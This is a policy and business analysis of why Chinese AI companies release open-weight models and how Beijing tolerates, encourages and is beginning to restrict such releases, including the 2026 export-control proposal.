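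Alibaba has the clearest commercial reason to release models such as Qwen, because it sells the computing power needed to run them. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open source benefits the company by driving demand for training and running models. He contrasts Alibaba with companies that only develop models, which struggle to make money from open source.

Alibaba's cloud business earned $7.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and its annual growth rate rose to 45 percent. The chief executive, Wu Yongming, credited the open-source ecosystem with increasing demand for cloud services, according to 张. Neither figure isolates the effect of free Qwen models, because closed models need cloud computing too and developers can run Qwen just as easily on Amazon's servers. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed while opening smaller Qwen4 models, which suggests that it now thinks the small ones are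 enough to attract developers.

The start-ups have no large cloud business and need other income. In 2025 Z.ai earned 73.7 percent of its revenue by installing models on the machines of government bodies, state companies and banks, at a gross margin of about 49 percent. It then cut this work back because each installation requires its own staff and upkeep. In the first half of 2026 installations brought in 13.5 percent of revenue, and Z.ai relied more on standard cloud and API services, which have a lower margin.

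DeepSeek relies mainly on API sales to businesses. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an account of leaked minutes from a 2026 meeting between Liang and investors, points out that under the MIT licence the company earns nothing from customers who run its models themselves. But DeepSeek runs its own models very cheaply. The research firm Rhodium Group reported an API gross margin of about 83 percent in July 2026, while Epoch estimated 70 to 80 percent for the V4 models. A competitor with the same weights but less efficient software would earn less at the same price. Releasing its serving software, which DeepSeek began to do in October 2026, may therefore cost the company more income than releasing the weights.

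### Undercutting American prices

Chinese models are much cheaper to use. Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) cites a comparison by Rhodium in which leading Chinese models mostly cost $0.04 to $0.50 per standard task, while Anthropic's strongest Claude models cost about $2 to $4.

A company can cut prices without publishing anything. When DeepSeek launched V2 in May 2024 at about one-seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, ByteDance matched the price with a closed model. Liang said in his interview that DeepSeek's costs had fallen and it charged slightly more than cost, and that it had not set out to take rivals' users. But open weights make low prices harder to reverse, because the original developer cannot raise its price far above what other hosts charge.

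Kotasthane and colleagues see open release as a deliberate strategy to reduce what American companies can charge, and therefore what they can spend on research, by offering free models that are nearly as good. OpenAI cut the API price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent on 30 July 2026, shortly after Moonshot posted Kimi K3's weights. Huxiu treats the cut as part of this price competition, but OpenAI may have had other reasons, such as lower running costs. American companies still have large revenues, which Rhodium put at $65 billion a year for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI.

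This strategy would also be odd for a start-up. Every Chinese developer would benefit if OpenAI became weaker, but only the company that gave away its model would bear the cost. Releases hurt Chinese rivals as well. Z.ai's shares fell 40 percent in two days after Moonshot launched K3, according to Fortune. Lower American prices may be a welcome result of openness, but they are a weak reason for Moonshot or DeepSeek to choose it.

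### Too few chips to serve demand

Training a model takes a fixed amount of computing, but running it takes more with every user. American export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to the best chips for both. A company that cannot serve all the customers who want its model loses little by letting others serve them. Chan said of Moonshot in Scientific American that wide adoption can extend a company's influence even when it lacks the hardware to serve every user.

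Moonshot has been short of capacity. CnTechPost reported that after the company launched K2.5 in early 2026, its API quotas tightened so much that some business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars in advance for priority. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said that year that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute".

Kotasthane and colleagues call the chip explanation a myth. They cite reports of unused capacity at Chinese cloud providers and argue that older chips can run models well enough. They add that if scarcity were the cause, the companies with the fewest chips would be the most open, yet Alibaba, which has the largest cloud in China, released the most models.

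Neither argument is decisive. Spare capacity at a cloud provider helps Moonshot only if it includes the right chips at a price Moonshot can pay. Alibaba also has a cloud business to promote, so its behaviour is weak evidence of a start-up's motives. And by November 2026 the pattern among the strongest models had reversed. Alibaba was withholding Qwen4-Max, while Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

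A better reason to doubt that scarce computing is the main motive is that a company whose customers are queuing to pay in advance could keep its model closed and raise the price. Scarcity makes an open release cheaper, because the developer could not have served the customers it loses, but the company still needs some other reason to publish. Kotasthane and colleagues similarly allow that limited computing may remove one obstacle to openness.

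### Revenue and funding in 2026

The companies' finances changed quickly in 2026. The table gives annualised revenue (usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) from the Rhodium and Epoch studies. For ByteDance and Alibaba, the figures mainly cover revenue from selling access to models.

| Company | Annualised revenue, mid-2026 | Funding and listings in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | About $4 billion | – |
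| Alibaba | About $2.4 billion | Announced a HK$80 billion share sale for AI |
| Z.ai | $1.6–1.8 billion | Listed in Hong Kong in January; raised about 27 billion yuan in July and $5 billion in September |
| Moonshot | About $1 billion | Raised about $7.5 billion by August; filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong |
| MiniMax | About $0.8 billion | Listed in Hong Kong in January |
| DeepSeek | $0.5–1 billion | First outside funding, about 50 billion yuan; preparing to list in Shanghai |

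The two figures for DeepSeek's revenue come from different studies. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) gives Rhodium's estimate of $500 million, and Epoch's estimate is about twice as high. By either estimate, all the Chinese companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Revenue has grown fast but has not covered the cost of new models. Z.ai's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. MiniMax earned $116.6 million in the first half of the year and spent $296.9 million on research and development. DeepSeek, which had no plans to raise money in 2024, was seeking a second 50 billion yuan by August 2026. According to Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), Liang told investors he would like to spend the money within six months if possible.

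Investors are paying for revenue that these companies do not yet have. Rhodium valued DeepSeek at 163 times its annualised revenue and Moonshot at 50 times, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 times for Anthropic. Those valuations make sense only if the companies eventually collect much more of the money that people spend on their models.

### Do companies close as they catch up?

If openness is a strategy for companies that are behind, they can be expected to abandon it as they near the frontier or when they need income. ChinaTalk argued in April 2026 that Chinese developers already needed income. They had far less money than American developers, and the state showed little sign of paying for free models. Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. ChinaTalk expected that the leading developers would have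 to charge for their models, but that weaker ones would keep releasing open models for attention and smaller open models would survive as a way to find customers abroad.

The funding gap narrowed soon afterwards. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, compared with about 9 billion in all of 2025, according to ifeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). The 2026 total includes stock market listings, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but the increase is still very large. With that much capital, a company can put off choosing between openness and income. The choice will probably be harder later, when shareholders want returns.

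Developers also kept releasing strong open models. Forkast counted four releases from four Chinese developers between 27 July and 25 August 2026. Two of them, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, were smaller "Flash" models, which ChinaTalk had expected to stay open. The other two, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, were flagships, so they are much stronger evidence against ChinaTalk's forecast.

The Strategist predicted that some models would be open and others closed. It cited the split inside Moonshot and an article in which Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie described open and closed source as the industry's "two legs". This prediction fits the rest of 2026 best, although a mixed forecast is also the hardest to get wrong.

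Moonshot came closest to the American frontier in October and still released its weights. Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, which need the income least, keep some or all of their strongest models closed. Neither closeness to the frontier nor need for money is a good predictor of whether a company releases its models. Existing customers seem to matter more, because a large company can sell a closed model to people who already use its other products, while a start-up has to find buyers. Yang's 2024 argument remains untested because it was about a company in the lead, and no Chinese developer has yet had the best model overall.

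The start-ups are looking for ways to charge for their models while keeping them open. Kimi K3's licence allows most uses for free. But a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in yearly revenue, as Exploring ChatGPT explains. In August 2026, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and wanted up to 30 percent of their revenue from K3. Amazon added Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to its cloud service in October and will share revenue with Z.ai. Goldman Sachs calls this approach "paid weights" (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*).

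Such licences may be hard to enforce. 张 notes that American copyright law usually requires a human author, so a court might not protect weights that an automated process produced. Moonshot would also have trouble checking how much a host earns from K3. A large cloud provider may still prefer to pay, if only to get technical support and early access to the next model.

### ByteDance, under the same government

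ByteDance faces the same censors, filing rules and official slogans as DeepSeek, but it keeps its main models closed. Wallstreetcn's *海外研究员眼中的中国AI* summarises a report by an anonymous researcher, FleetingBits, who overstates this by claiming that ByteDance releases no open models.

Most benefits of openness are worth less to ByteDance than to a start-up. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao already has hundreds of millions of users, so it does not need free downloads to become known. The company's cloud division, Volcano Engine, handled 49.5 percent of the model traffic on China's public clouds in 2025, measured in tokens. If ByteDance released the model behind that traffic, other clouds could offer the same model, as Z.ai's competitors did on OpenRouter.

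ByteDance also earns money from its models indirectly. Its Seedance video generator has made short dramas much cheaper to produce, and their producers buy advertising on Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok. About 128,000 short dramas came out in the first quarter of 2026, more than 95 percent of them AI-generated. If ByteDance released Seedance openly, it would lose the fees for using it and an advantage over rival video platforms. It might still earn just as much from advertising, so the advertising income does not by itself explain the secrecy.

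State direction therefore cannot fully explain open releases. If Beijing required developers to publish their weights, it would hardly have exempted the maker of China's most popular chatbot. Officials may still encourage openness, and companies may listen. According to The Strategist, Alibaba promised in July 2026 to open Qwen3.8 probably because Xi had just called for openness. But Alibaba made the promise three days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, so it may have been responding to a competitor. Either way, the effect did not last, and Alibaba launched its next flagship without open weights four months later.

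## Why does the Chinese government allow it?

The Chinese government does not require companies to publish their weights, but it lets DeepSeek and Moonshot do so, even though nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. Officials have never explained this choice in detail, so analysts have to infer the reasons from plans, speeches, spending and the releases that officials allow. The five main explanations lead to different predictions, though several could be true at once.

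| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Deliberate industrial policy | Plans and money for open models come before the main releases, and officials press closed companies to open up |
| Prestige and influence | Officials promote open models mainly to foreign audiences, especially in poorer countries, and do so more once the models succeed |
| An answer to American chip controls | Officials favour models that run on Chinese chips, and lose interest in openness if China gets enough chips |
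| Little threat to party rule | Rules stay strict for public chatbots and loose for weights, and any change comes from some other danger |
| A balance not yet settled | Officials encourage openness and prepare restrictions at the same time |

### What the state could gain

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, makes the fullest case that the Chinese government allows open release for reasons of industrial policy. Luong describes two cycles that feed each other. In the digital one, free models attract developers around the world, whose work on them helps Chinese companies build better ones. In the physical one, Chinese factories, warehouses and robots run cheap models and produce data that improves the models further. Chinese governments help fund both cycles. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills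 by up to half, and Beijing subsidises access to models through APIs.

However, the physical cycle does not depend on giving weights to foreigners. A car factory in Wuhan could run a closed Chinese model under licence and produce equally useful data. Luong is also less certain about motive than the paper's argument suggests, calling it "an open question" whether China prefers this approach or adopted it out of necessity.

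*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) puts more weight on necessity. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May 2026 that China had only five percent of America's computing power. If a company publishes its weights, developers elsewhere can improve the model on their own hardware, and Chinese chip makers can tune their products to run it. Cheung and Wang also see a security benefit, because ministries, banks and the army can run a downloaded model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off.

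These are good reasons to share the weights with Huawei or a Chinese ministry, but weaker reasons to publish them. DeepSeek could give Huawei a private copy, and Z.ai has long installed models on government machines.

Influence, by contrast, requires foreigners to have the models. According to Xinhua, people around the world have downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times, and the agency stresses their value for developing countries and less-used languages. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. In *China wants the world to use its AI*, Tan (2026) also sees a chance to sell Chinese chips, cloud services and AI infrastructure abroad.

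But downloads are weak evidence of influence. A Kenyan company that runs Qwen on its own servers has not accepted any Chinese rules, and Beijing cannot threaten to switch the model off. China gains more leverage when a Chinese company also runs the servers. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa.

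The American government also wants open models for influence. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) notes that both governments' AI action plans call for them.

### "Open source and openness" since 2017

The Chinese government's principle of "Open-Source and Open" AI development is older than the large language models it now covers. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed it as one of four basic principles in the national AI plan released on 20 July 2017 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). Under this principle, the State Council asked companies, universities and research institutes to innovate together and share the results. It also wanted civilian and military researchers to exchange technology, and China to take part in global research. The principle could not have referred to the weights of large language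 models because, as Webster points out, Google researchers had only just published the paper that led to them. In the same plan, the State Council called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development.

Over the next few years, "open" often meant that outsiders could use a company's tools. A science ministry notice, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, covered "open innovation platforms", which Baidu, Tencent, Megvii and other companies built for areas such as speech recognition and computer vision. Ten more platforms opened in August 2019. Baidu later kept the weights of its first language models private, so it evidently saw no conflict with the official policy of openness.

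In its 2021 five-year plan, the government encouraged institutions to publish their code. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, included one line encouraging open-source AI. The State Council went further in August 2025 with its "AI+" policy, a plan to spread AI through the whole economy. It encouraged academic organisations to count open-source contributions alongside publications when judging scholars' work. The policy's overall requirements list "openness and sharing" right next to "security and controllability" in CSET's translation, *Opinions of the State Council* (2025).

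The phrase has remained broad. Xinhua applied it to the design of AI chips in March 2026, according to The Strategist. That November it was the theme of the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. *At WIC Wuzhen, China Makes the Case for Owning AI* (2026), a China Economic Net column, presents the question there as who gets to own AI.

### What did Xi promise in Shanghai?

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he was attending in person for the first time. According to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he first urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He then said that AI must be "secure and controllable", and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. His other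 two points concerned cultural diversity and global governance. He also promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars, and welcomed a new World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries had joined as founding members.

Chen, Hall and Baptista, reporting for Reuters, presented the speech as promoting open-source technology and challenging American influence. Other analysts doubt that Xi committed the state to much, and they disagree about three things.

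One question is what the phrase covers. The Strategist argues that it includes research, developer tools and data sets as well as models, so officials could withdraw frontier models without breaking any promise. It also points to a statement by the chair of the conference's governance meeting, which called an open-source ecosystem important but asked governments to "respect enterprise's independent choices" on matters such as intellectual property. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, reads Xi's line as a clear endorsement of open source. Both readings can be right. Chinese speakers use "open source" for open weights, so Xi endorsed the practice in general, but he promised nothing about the strongest models.

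Analysts also differ on how much it matters that Xi repeated an old position. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, found the repetition notable because many people had expected Chinese companies to stop opening their models. Sheehan gives it less weight because the line closely resembles the one from 2023, and he would have expected something stronger if the leadership were fully committed to this policy. He tentatively reads a proverb near the end of the speech, "A man of wisdom adapts to changes", as a warning that the policy could change.

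The third disagreement is about control. Sheehan explains that in the 2010s "controllable" mostly meant that the state controlled the technology China relied on. Later it could also mean that humans stay in charge of AI, or that industrial systems behave reliably. Near the end of the speech, Xi called for better measures against "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, in the DigiChina forum, says this was Xi's first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. She finds it unclear whether the talk of restricting Chinese models comes from fear of dangerous AI or fear of losing know-how to foreigners. A government worried about know-how would want to restrict open-weight models and papers that help competitors, even harmless ones, while a government worried about dangerous AI could limit its restrictions to models that might do serious damage.

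The demand for security is an important part of the speech, and Webster objects to readings that leave it out. In 2014 Xi called security "a precondition of development", and the 2023 interim measures require equal emphasis on both. Mandarin generally uses one word for "safety" and "security", so Xi's remarks can cover both accidents and attacks. Based on the speech, Schaefer expects both continued open releases and stricter testing before them. Xi did not say what officials should do when a model is good for development but bad for security.

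### Why officials may not be worried yet

Webster, a Stanford researcher who edits DigiChina, has made the most detailed argument about how officials weigh these risks. He infers that officials did not think the risk of releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 was unacceptable, since they could have stopped the releases. He suggests several reasons, which he calls hypotheses, based on a year of conversations with Chinese and foreign experts.

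Webster first considers whether the party will restrict open models once dissidents can use them to get around censorship. Some observers expect this, but he thinks it is unlikely because dissidents would still face identity checks and surveillance on Chinese platforms. He adds that running the most capable models at full capacity can take hardware worth millions of dollars. That point doesn't apply to small models, so his argument depends mostly on surveillance. It is still persuasive, because a small model can help dissidents write material but not distribute it widely.

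Webster thinks cyberattacks are a more likely reason for the state to step in. Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. If a Chinese company published a similar model, criminals or hostile states could use it to attack important Chinese systems. Other countries might also blame China for an attack made with a Chinese model, as many people blamed it for the Covid pandemic.

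Even so, he expects officials to act later than many foreigners assume. China was already vulnerable to American spying and sabotage, and the United States has stronger models of its own. A new open model makes a large difference only if some attacker has the skill, computing power and motive to attack China and lacks only a better model. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego quoted by Shen (2026) in the South China Morning Post, focuses more on how capable the model is. He says that as open models approach Mythos, China may decide, as the United States did, that they are too dangerous to release. Kimi K3 was probably not such a model, since in American and British government tests the top Chinese models were well behind the best American ones at hacking.

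The risk of biological and chemical weapons could also change officials' minds, especially if somebody demonstrated that a model could help to make one. Officials could respond by banning open weights, but they could instead require developers to remove dangerous information from the training data or to train models to refuse certain requests.

Finally, Chinese experts have told Webster that being behind gives China some warning of new dangers. If the leading American models are about six months ahead, American companies will probably run into those dangers first, and Beijing can then block unreleased Chinese models. This reason gets weaker as the gap closes, and the warning comes too late for models that people have already downloaded.

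Webster is wary of asking when China will close its models, because he thinks foreigners who keep asking this assume that it should want to. He compares them with the American scholars who spent years asking when a richer China would become a democracy, which one of his professors likened to waiting for Godot.

### Does leaving a release alone mean approving it?

Webster concludes only that officials did not find the releases unacceptable. Officials might leave a release alone because they welcome it, because they have failed to assess it, or because they cannot agree on what to do. Their inaction reflects a judgement only if they knew about the release in time and understood what the model could do.

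Senior officials almost certainly considered Kimi K3 before Moonshot posted its weights. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, and posted the weights less than two weeks later. Contributors to the DigiChina forum were asked about the model's "seemingly coordinated" launch. The Ministry of Commerce had recently met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). There is much less evidence that anyone in government weighed DeepSeek's decision to release V4 in April.

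It is less clear whether officials understood K3's abilities. The Wire China warns that, without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, some judgements about which models are safe to release may be wrong. If so, officials may have accepted a risk without knowing how large it was.

Officials may also have disagreed with one another. In the same month that Reuters reported the commerce ministry's talks about restrictions, the state planning agency published an action plan for AI cooperation abroad, which included promoting Chinese open models. When agencies disagree, a release goes ahead unless someone stops it, because no one has to approve it. The timing probably also protected K3, since blocking it just after Xi had praised open source would have embarrassed him in front of the countries he was courting. Officials might treat a similar model differently at another time.

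The state clearly tolerated K3, but Webster does not show that it approved the release. He offers no evidence that officials reviewed the model and agreed to its publication.

### Did policy lead or follow?

If industrial policy led to open models, the policy should have come first. The table lists the main policy documents and state funding alongside what the companies did.

| Date | Policy and state money | Companies |
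|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | National AI plan adopts "open source and openness" | – |
| Oct 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative encourages open-source AI | – |
| March 2024 | Government first proposes "AI+" | Moonshot's founder calls open release irrational for a leading company |
| May 2024 | State chip fund raises $47.5 billion | DeepSeek-V2 |
| Dec 2024 – Jan 2025 | Premier invites DeepSeek's founder to a symposium after V3 | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 |
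| March 2025 | Planning agency announces a goal of building a system of open-source models | – |
| April 2025 | Party leaders hold a study session on AI | Qwen3 |
| June 2025 | – | Baidu opens Ernie 4.5 |
| July – Aug 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan and full "AI+" policy | Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 |
| April 2026 | – | DeepSeek-V4 |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech and a plan to promote open models abroad | Kimi K3 |

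The slogan came years before the models, but most of the specific support for open models came after DeepSeek's success. In Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory*, Nathan Lambert argues that companies probably chose openness to catch up with American rivals. The government then adopted a strategy that was already working. The State Council had made AI a national strategic priority in 2017, and regulators had written rules for chatbots in 2023, so Lambert overstates his case when he calls AI "a fringe issue" for Beijing before DeepSeek. Still, top leaders seem to have paid more attention afterwards. The April 2025 session of the Politburo, the party's leadership body, was its first on AI since 2018, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Even then, the official summary emphasised Chinese chips and software, along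 with new laws and risk monitoring.

The companies' behavior also fits Lambert's account. Seven years after the 2017 plan, Moonshot, Baidu and Z.ai still kept their main models closed. Z.ai's product director, Li Zixuan, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that R1 had changed the minds of the company's leadership. "You can be really famous for open sourcing your model," Li said, and still earn something from the API. Official encouragement may also have helped, since all three companies released their main open models of 2025 after the planning agency's announcement that March. But Li credited a competitor's success, and DeepSeek had started publishing well before the announcement. Kotasthane and colleagues found no evidence that the party or the state had a role in DeepSeek's breakthrough.

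Much of the state money came earlier, but it was not for open models. Kotasthane and colleagues put state-led investment in semiconductors at more than $150 billion since 2014. Provinces also offer vouchers that cover 20 to 50 percent of the cloud computing costs of training a model. Closed developers need chips and computing as much as open ones do, so this money helps explain why China has strong AI companies, but not why they publish their work. The same is true of the government's long investment in universities, which trained most of DeepSeek's early staff.

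Some newer government support favours openness. Meinhardt and colleagues report that more and more local governments fund AI organisations and projects that work with open-source communities. Beijing's city plan, which Lambert quotes, encourages developers to open-source large base models.

The state may therefore have played a larger role in companies' decisions to publish openly since 2025. Lambert points out that such a change would be hard to see from outside, because companies would keep releasing models even if their reasons had changed. The early timeline shows that DeepSeek did not need a government campaign to begin publishing, but not how much official praise influenced Moonshot in 2026.

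### Which explanations fit the evidence?

The idea that the government directed companies to release their models openly as industrial policy fits the evidence worst. The specific plans mostly came after the releases, the largest sums went to chips, and Alibaba still keeps its latest flagship model closed. A weaker version, in which the government built up the industry and later encouraged a practice its companies had chosen, fits well.

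Prestige helps to explain why the government kept supporting openness after R1. Officials promote open models most prominently at international conferences, and they have done so more since DeepSeek became famous. *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, presents open models as a way to keep AI from remaining in the hands of large technology companies. But the diplomacy began before DeepSeek became famous. China's October 2023 initiative criticised countries that form "exclusive groups" to hold back others' AI.

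The desire for prestige and influence is much harder to separate from the response to chip controls. The United States imposed its controls in October 2022, before any of the releases in the table, so there is no earlier period without controls to compare them with. Both motives also lead officials to support the same things, such as wide foreign use and models that run on Huawei chips. If the United States let China buy all the chips it wanted and officials still promoted open weights, prestige and influence would be the better explanation.

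The explanation that the releases pose little threat to party rule is also difficult to test. It fits the strict rules for chatbots and loose ones for weights, but it explains only why officials saw no need to act. They would need another reason to encourage the releases.

The mixed signals of 2026 are best explained by an unsettled balance between openness and restriction. Kotasthane and colleagues had predicted that restrictions would begin around late 2028, once a few companies dominated the Chinese market, foreign users depended on Chinese technology and cheap models had done most of what they could to lower American prices. Beijing proposed export controls about two years earlier, in October 2026, though this was only a proposal. Weeks later, the Wuzhen conference, which China's internet regulator has backed since it began, had the theme "Open Source and Openness".

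## How can the state stop a release, and where has it drawn the line?

Officials who want to keep a model in China have to act before its developer uploads the weights. For most of 2026 they worked case by case, limiting travel by AI staff, reversing a foreign takeover and calling companies in for private talks. In October they proposed written export rules that would let most open releases go ahead, but developers would have to file the strongest models before releasing them.

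### Travel limits and the Manus takeover

China has extended its travel curbs to top AI staff at private companies, according to coverage linked to a July Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Some DeepSeek executives have reportedly faced such curbs.

Travel curbs protect what engineers know but have never written down, such as which training runs failed and why, and make it harder for foreign companies to hire them. They do not stop anyone from uploading a file. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team. If officials agree, they can consistently restrict engineers' travel while allowing the company to release its models. The curbs may also give officials some influence over a company's other decisions, since its executives need to travel to meet foreign customers and investors.

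The state has also stopped a transfer of ownership. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered the American company Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. Authorities investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws. In early June the government tightened its control of overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data.

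Officials could order Meta to reverse the purchase because Meta could give the company back. They couldn't reverse an open release this way, because the model would already be in the hands of thousands of unknown recipients. A blocked release would also be much harder for outsiders to notice than a blocked takeover, because a company that drops its plan to post a model may never disclose the plan.

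### Talks with the companies

In the month before 8 July 2026, officials met leading technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The commerce ministry led the meetings and the state planning agency sent officials, according to people who spoke to Reuters anonymously. Two of them said the limits could apply to open models as well as closed ones. The talks also covered unreleased models. One source said officials considered making the leak or theft of private AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who may fund AI start-ups.

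Neither the ministry nor the companies answered Reuters' questions, so these details depend on a few unnamed people, but the outline is probably right. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) relays a Financial Times report of 21 July that the ministry was consulting the same three companies. The report came four days after Xi praised open source in Shanghai, so his speech apparently did not end the talks. In October, the ministry said it had consulted major companies before publishing its proposal.

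Legal experts had already outlined a possible system at a roundtable in May, which an official journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised. Developers would only have to file basic open-source tools, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. For the most sensitive frontier models, developers would either be barred from publishing or be allowed to release them only inside China.

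### What Announcement 48 covers

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed, in Announcement 48, adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue. The catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export (prohibited) or may export only with a licence (restricted). According to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), 23 of the 40 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Of the 40, the ministries would prohibit 14 and restrict 26.

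The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The table lists the main examples from the ministry's explanation, 华尔街见闻's financial news report *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

| Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's "core data" that then provide services | Large models above a performance threshold |
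| High-performance agents mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities |
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Design of 2.5D and 3D AI chips, and 3D flash memory |
| – | AI information processing and voiceprint recognition |

Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at an industry website, told Global Times that "core" large models would be in the prohibited category and "important" ones in the restricted category. The prohibited entry for models depends on their training data, and the one for agents depends mainly on their use. DeepSeek or Moonshot could therefore publish a model as strong as any in the world without meeting either description, as long as they had not trained it on core data. The experts at the May roundtable had proposed a stricter rule that would bar the most sensitive frontier models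 themselves.

The two entries on hacking are harder to interpret. The ministry's spokesperson said that criminals or hostile groups could use AI-generated malicious code to attack infrastructure, defence and government systems. But a general-purpose model that programs well can look for vulnerabilities, and may also write malicious code if a user gets past its refusals. Officials could use the prohibited entry to stop a flagship release if they apply it to any model with the ability, but it will hardly affect open models if they apply it only to purpose-built tools. A company that cut the hacking material from its training data, as Moonshot did before posting Kimi K3.1 Pro, would have a better argument for being allowed to release its model than one that had done nothing.

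### The threshold for large models

The spokesperson said in a question-and-answer statement carried by ifeng that most of the listed technologies come with specific technical measures, but accounts of the threshold for large models differ. *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l'exportation de ses modèles d'IA* (Saillofest, 2026) says the ministries target weights and source code above a performance threshold, which they will define in the final version. It also cites a Bloomberg report that the threshold would be two trillion parameters or a place among the world's top ten models in tests of performance and security. Bloomberg's numbers are safer to treat as a likely design than as a settled rule.

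If Bloomberg is right, the size criterion alone would cover the largest recent flagship models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but not DeepSeek-R1, which is about a third of that size. All three are already public, so the practical question is how officials will treat their successors.

A model's size is easy to check but is a poor measure of its ability. A developer could keep a model just under two trillion parameters, or use distillation to pass much of a large model's ability to a smaller one. A ranking would cover small models that perform well, but someone would have to choose the tests. A model's rank can also change whenever a competitor launches a new model, so a model that needs a licence now might not need one a few months later.

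The size limit would also cover more models as they grow past two trillion parameters, while the top-ten criterion would never cover more than ten at once. The ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue. Without such updates, the size limit would gradually cover ordinary models as well as the best ones.

### Services, installations and open releases

The spokesperson said the main test for any particular product is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A company that lets foreigners use a restricted model through an API, a website, an app or a software subscription is not exporting the model's technology. The same goes for lightweight versions that run on a user's own device, although their weights may well leave China on a phone or in a car. But putting a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export.

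This is nearly the reverse of what the American government did in June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government later lifted the controls on Fable. Under the Chinese proposal, foreign customers could keep using even a restricted model online. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that this could let DeepSeek and Alibaba continue to expand abroad. However, the proposal would not stop a foreign rival from using distillation to copy some of a model's abilities through an API.

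The ministries' controls don't apply to technology that has already entered the public domain through open source, academic papers or other means, which includes the weights of R1, V4 and Kimi K3. A developer that wants to open-source listed AI technology for the first time would get an automatic licence. The spokesperson described this as basically "即报即出", meaning the company could export as soon as it had filed.

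According to Xinhua, automatic licences would also be available when Chinese companies build and run their own computing centres abroad, have chips made there, do joint research with foreign resources or help write international standards. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July, would get further help with exports for training and shared technology.

An automatic licence is easier to get than an ordinary one, but a company that needs one still has to tell the ministry before uploading its model, whereas it could upload an exempt model without telling anyone. The word "basically" also leaves officials some room to make exceptions.

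### One restricted model, four routes abroad

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a model with three trillion parameters, the new catalogue has taken effect, and the model counts as restricted but not prohibited. A bank in Brazil wants to use it.

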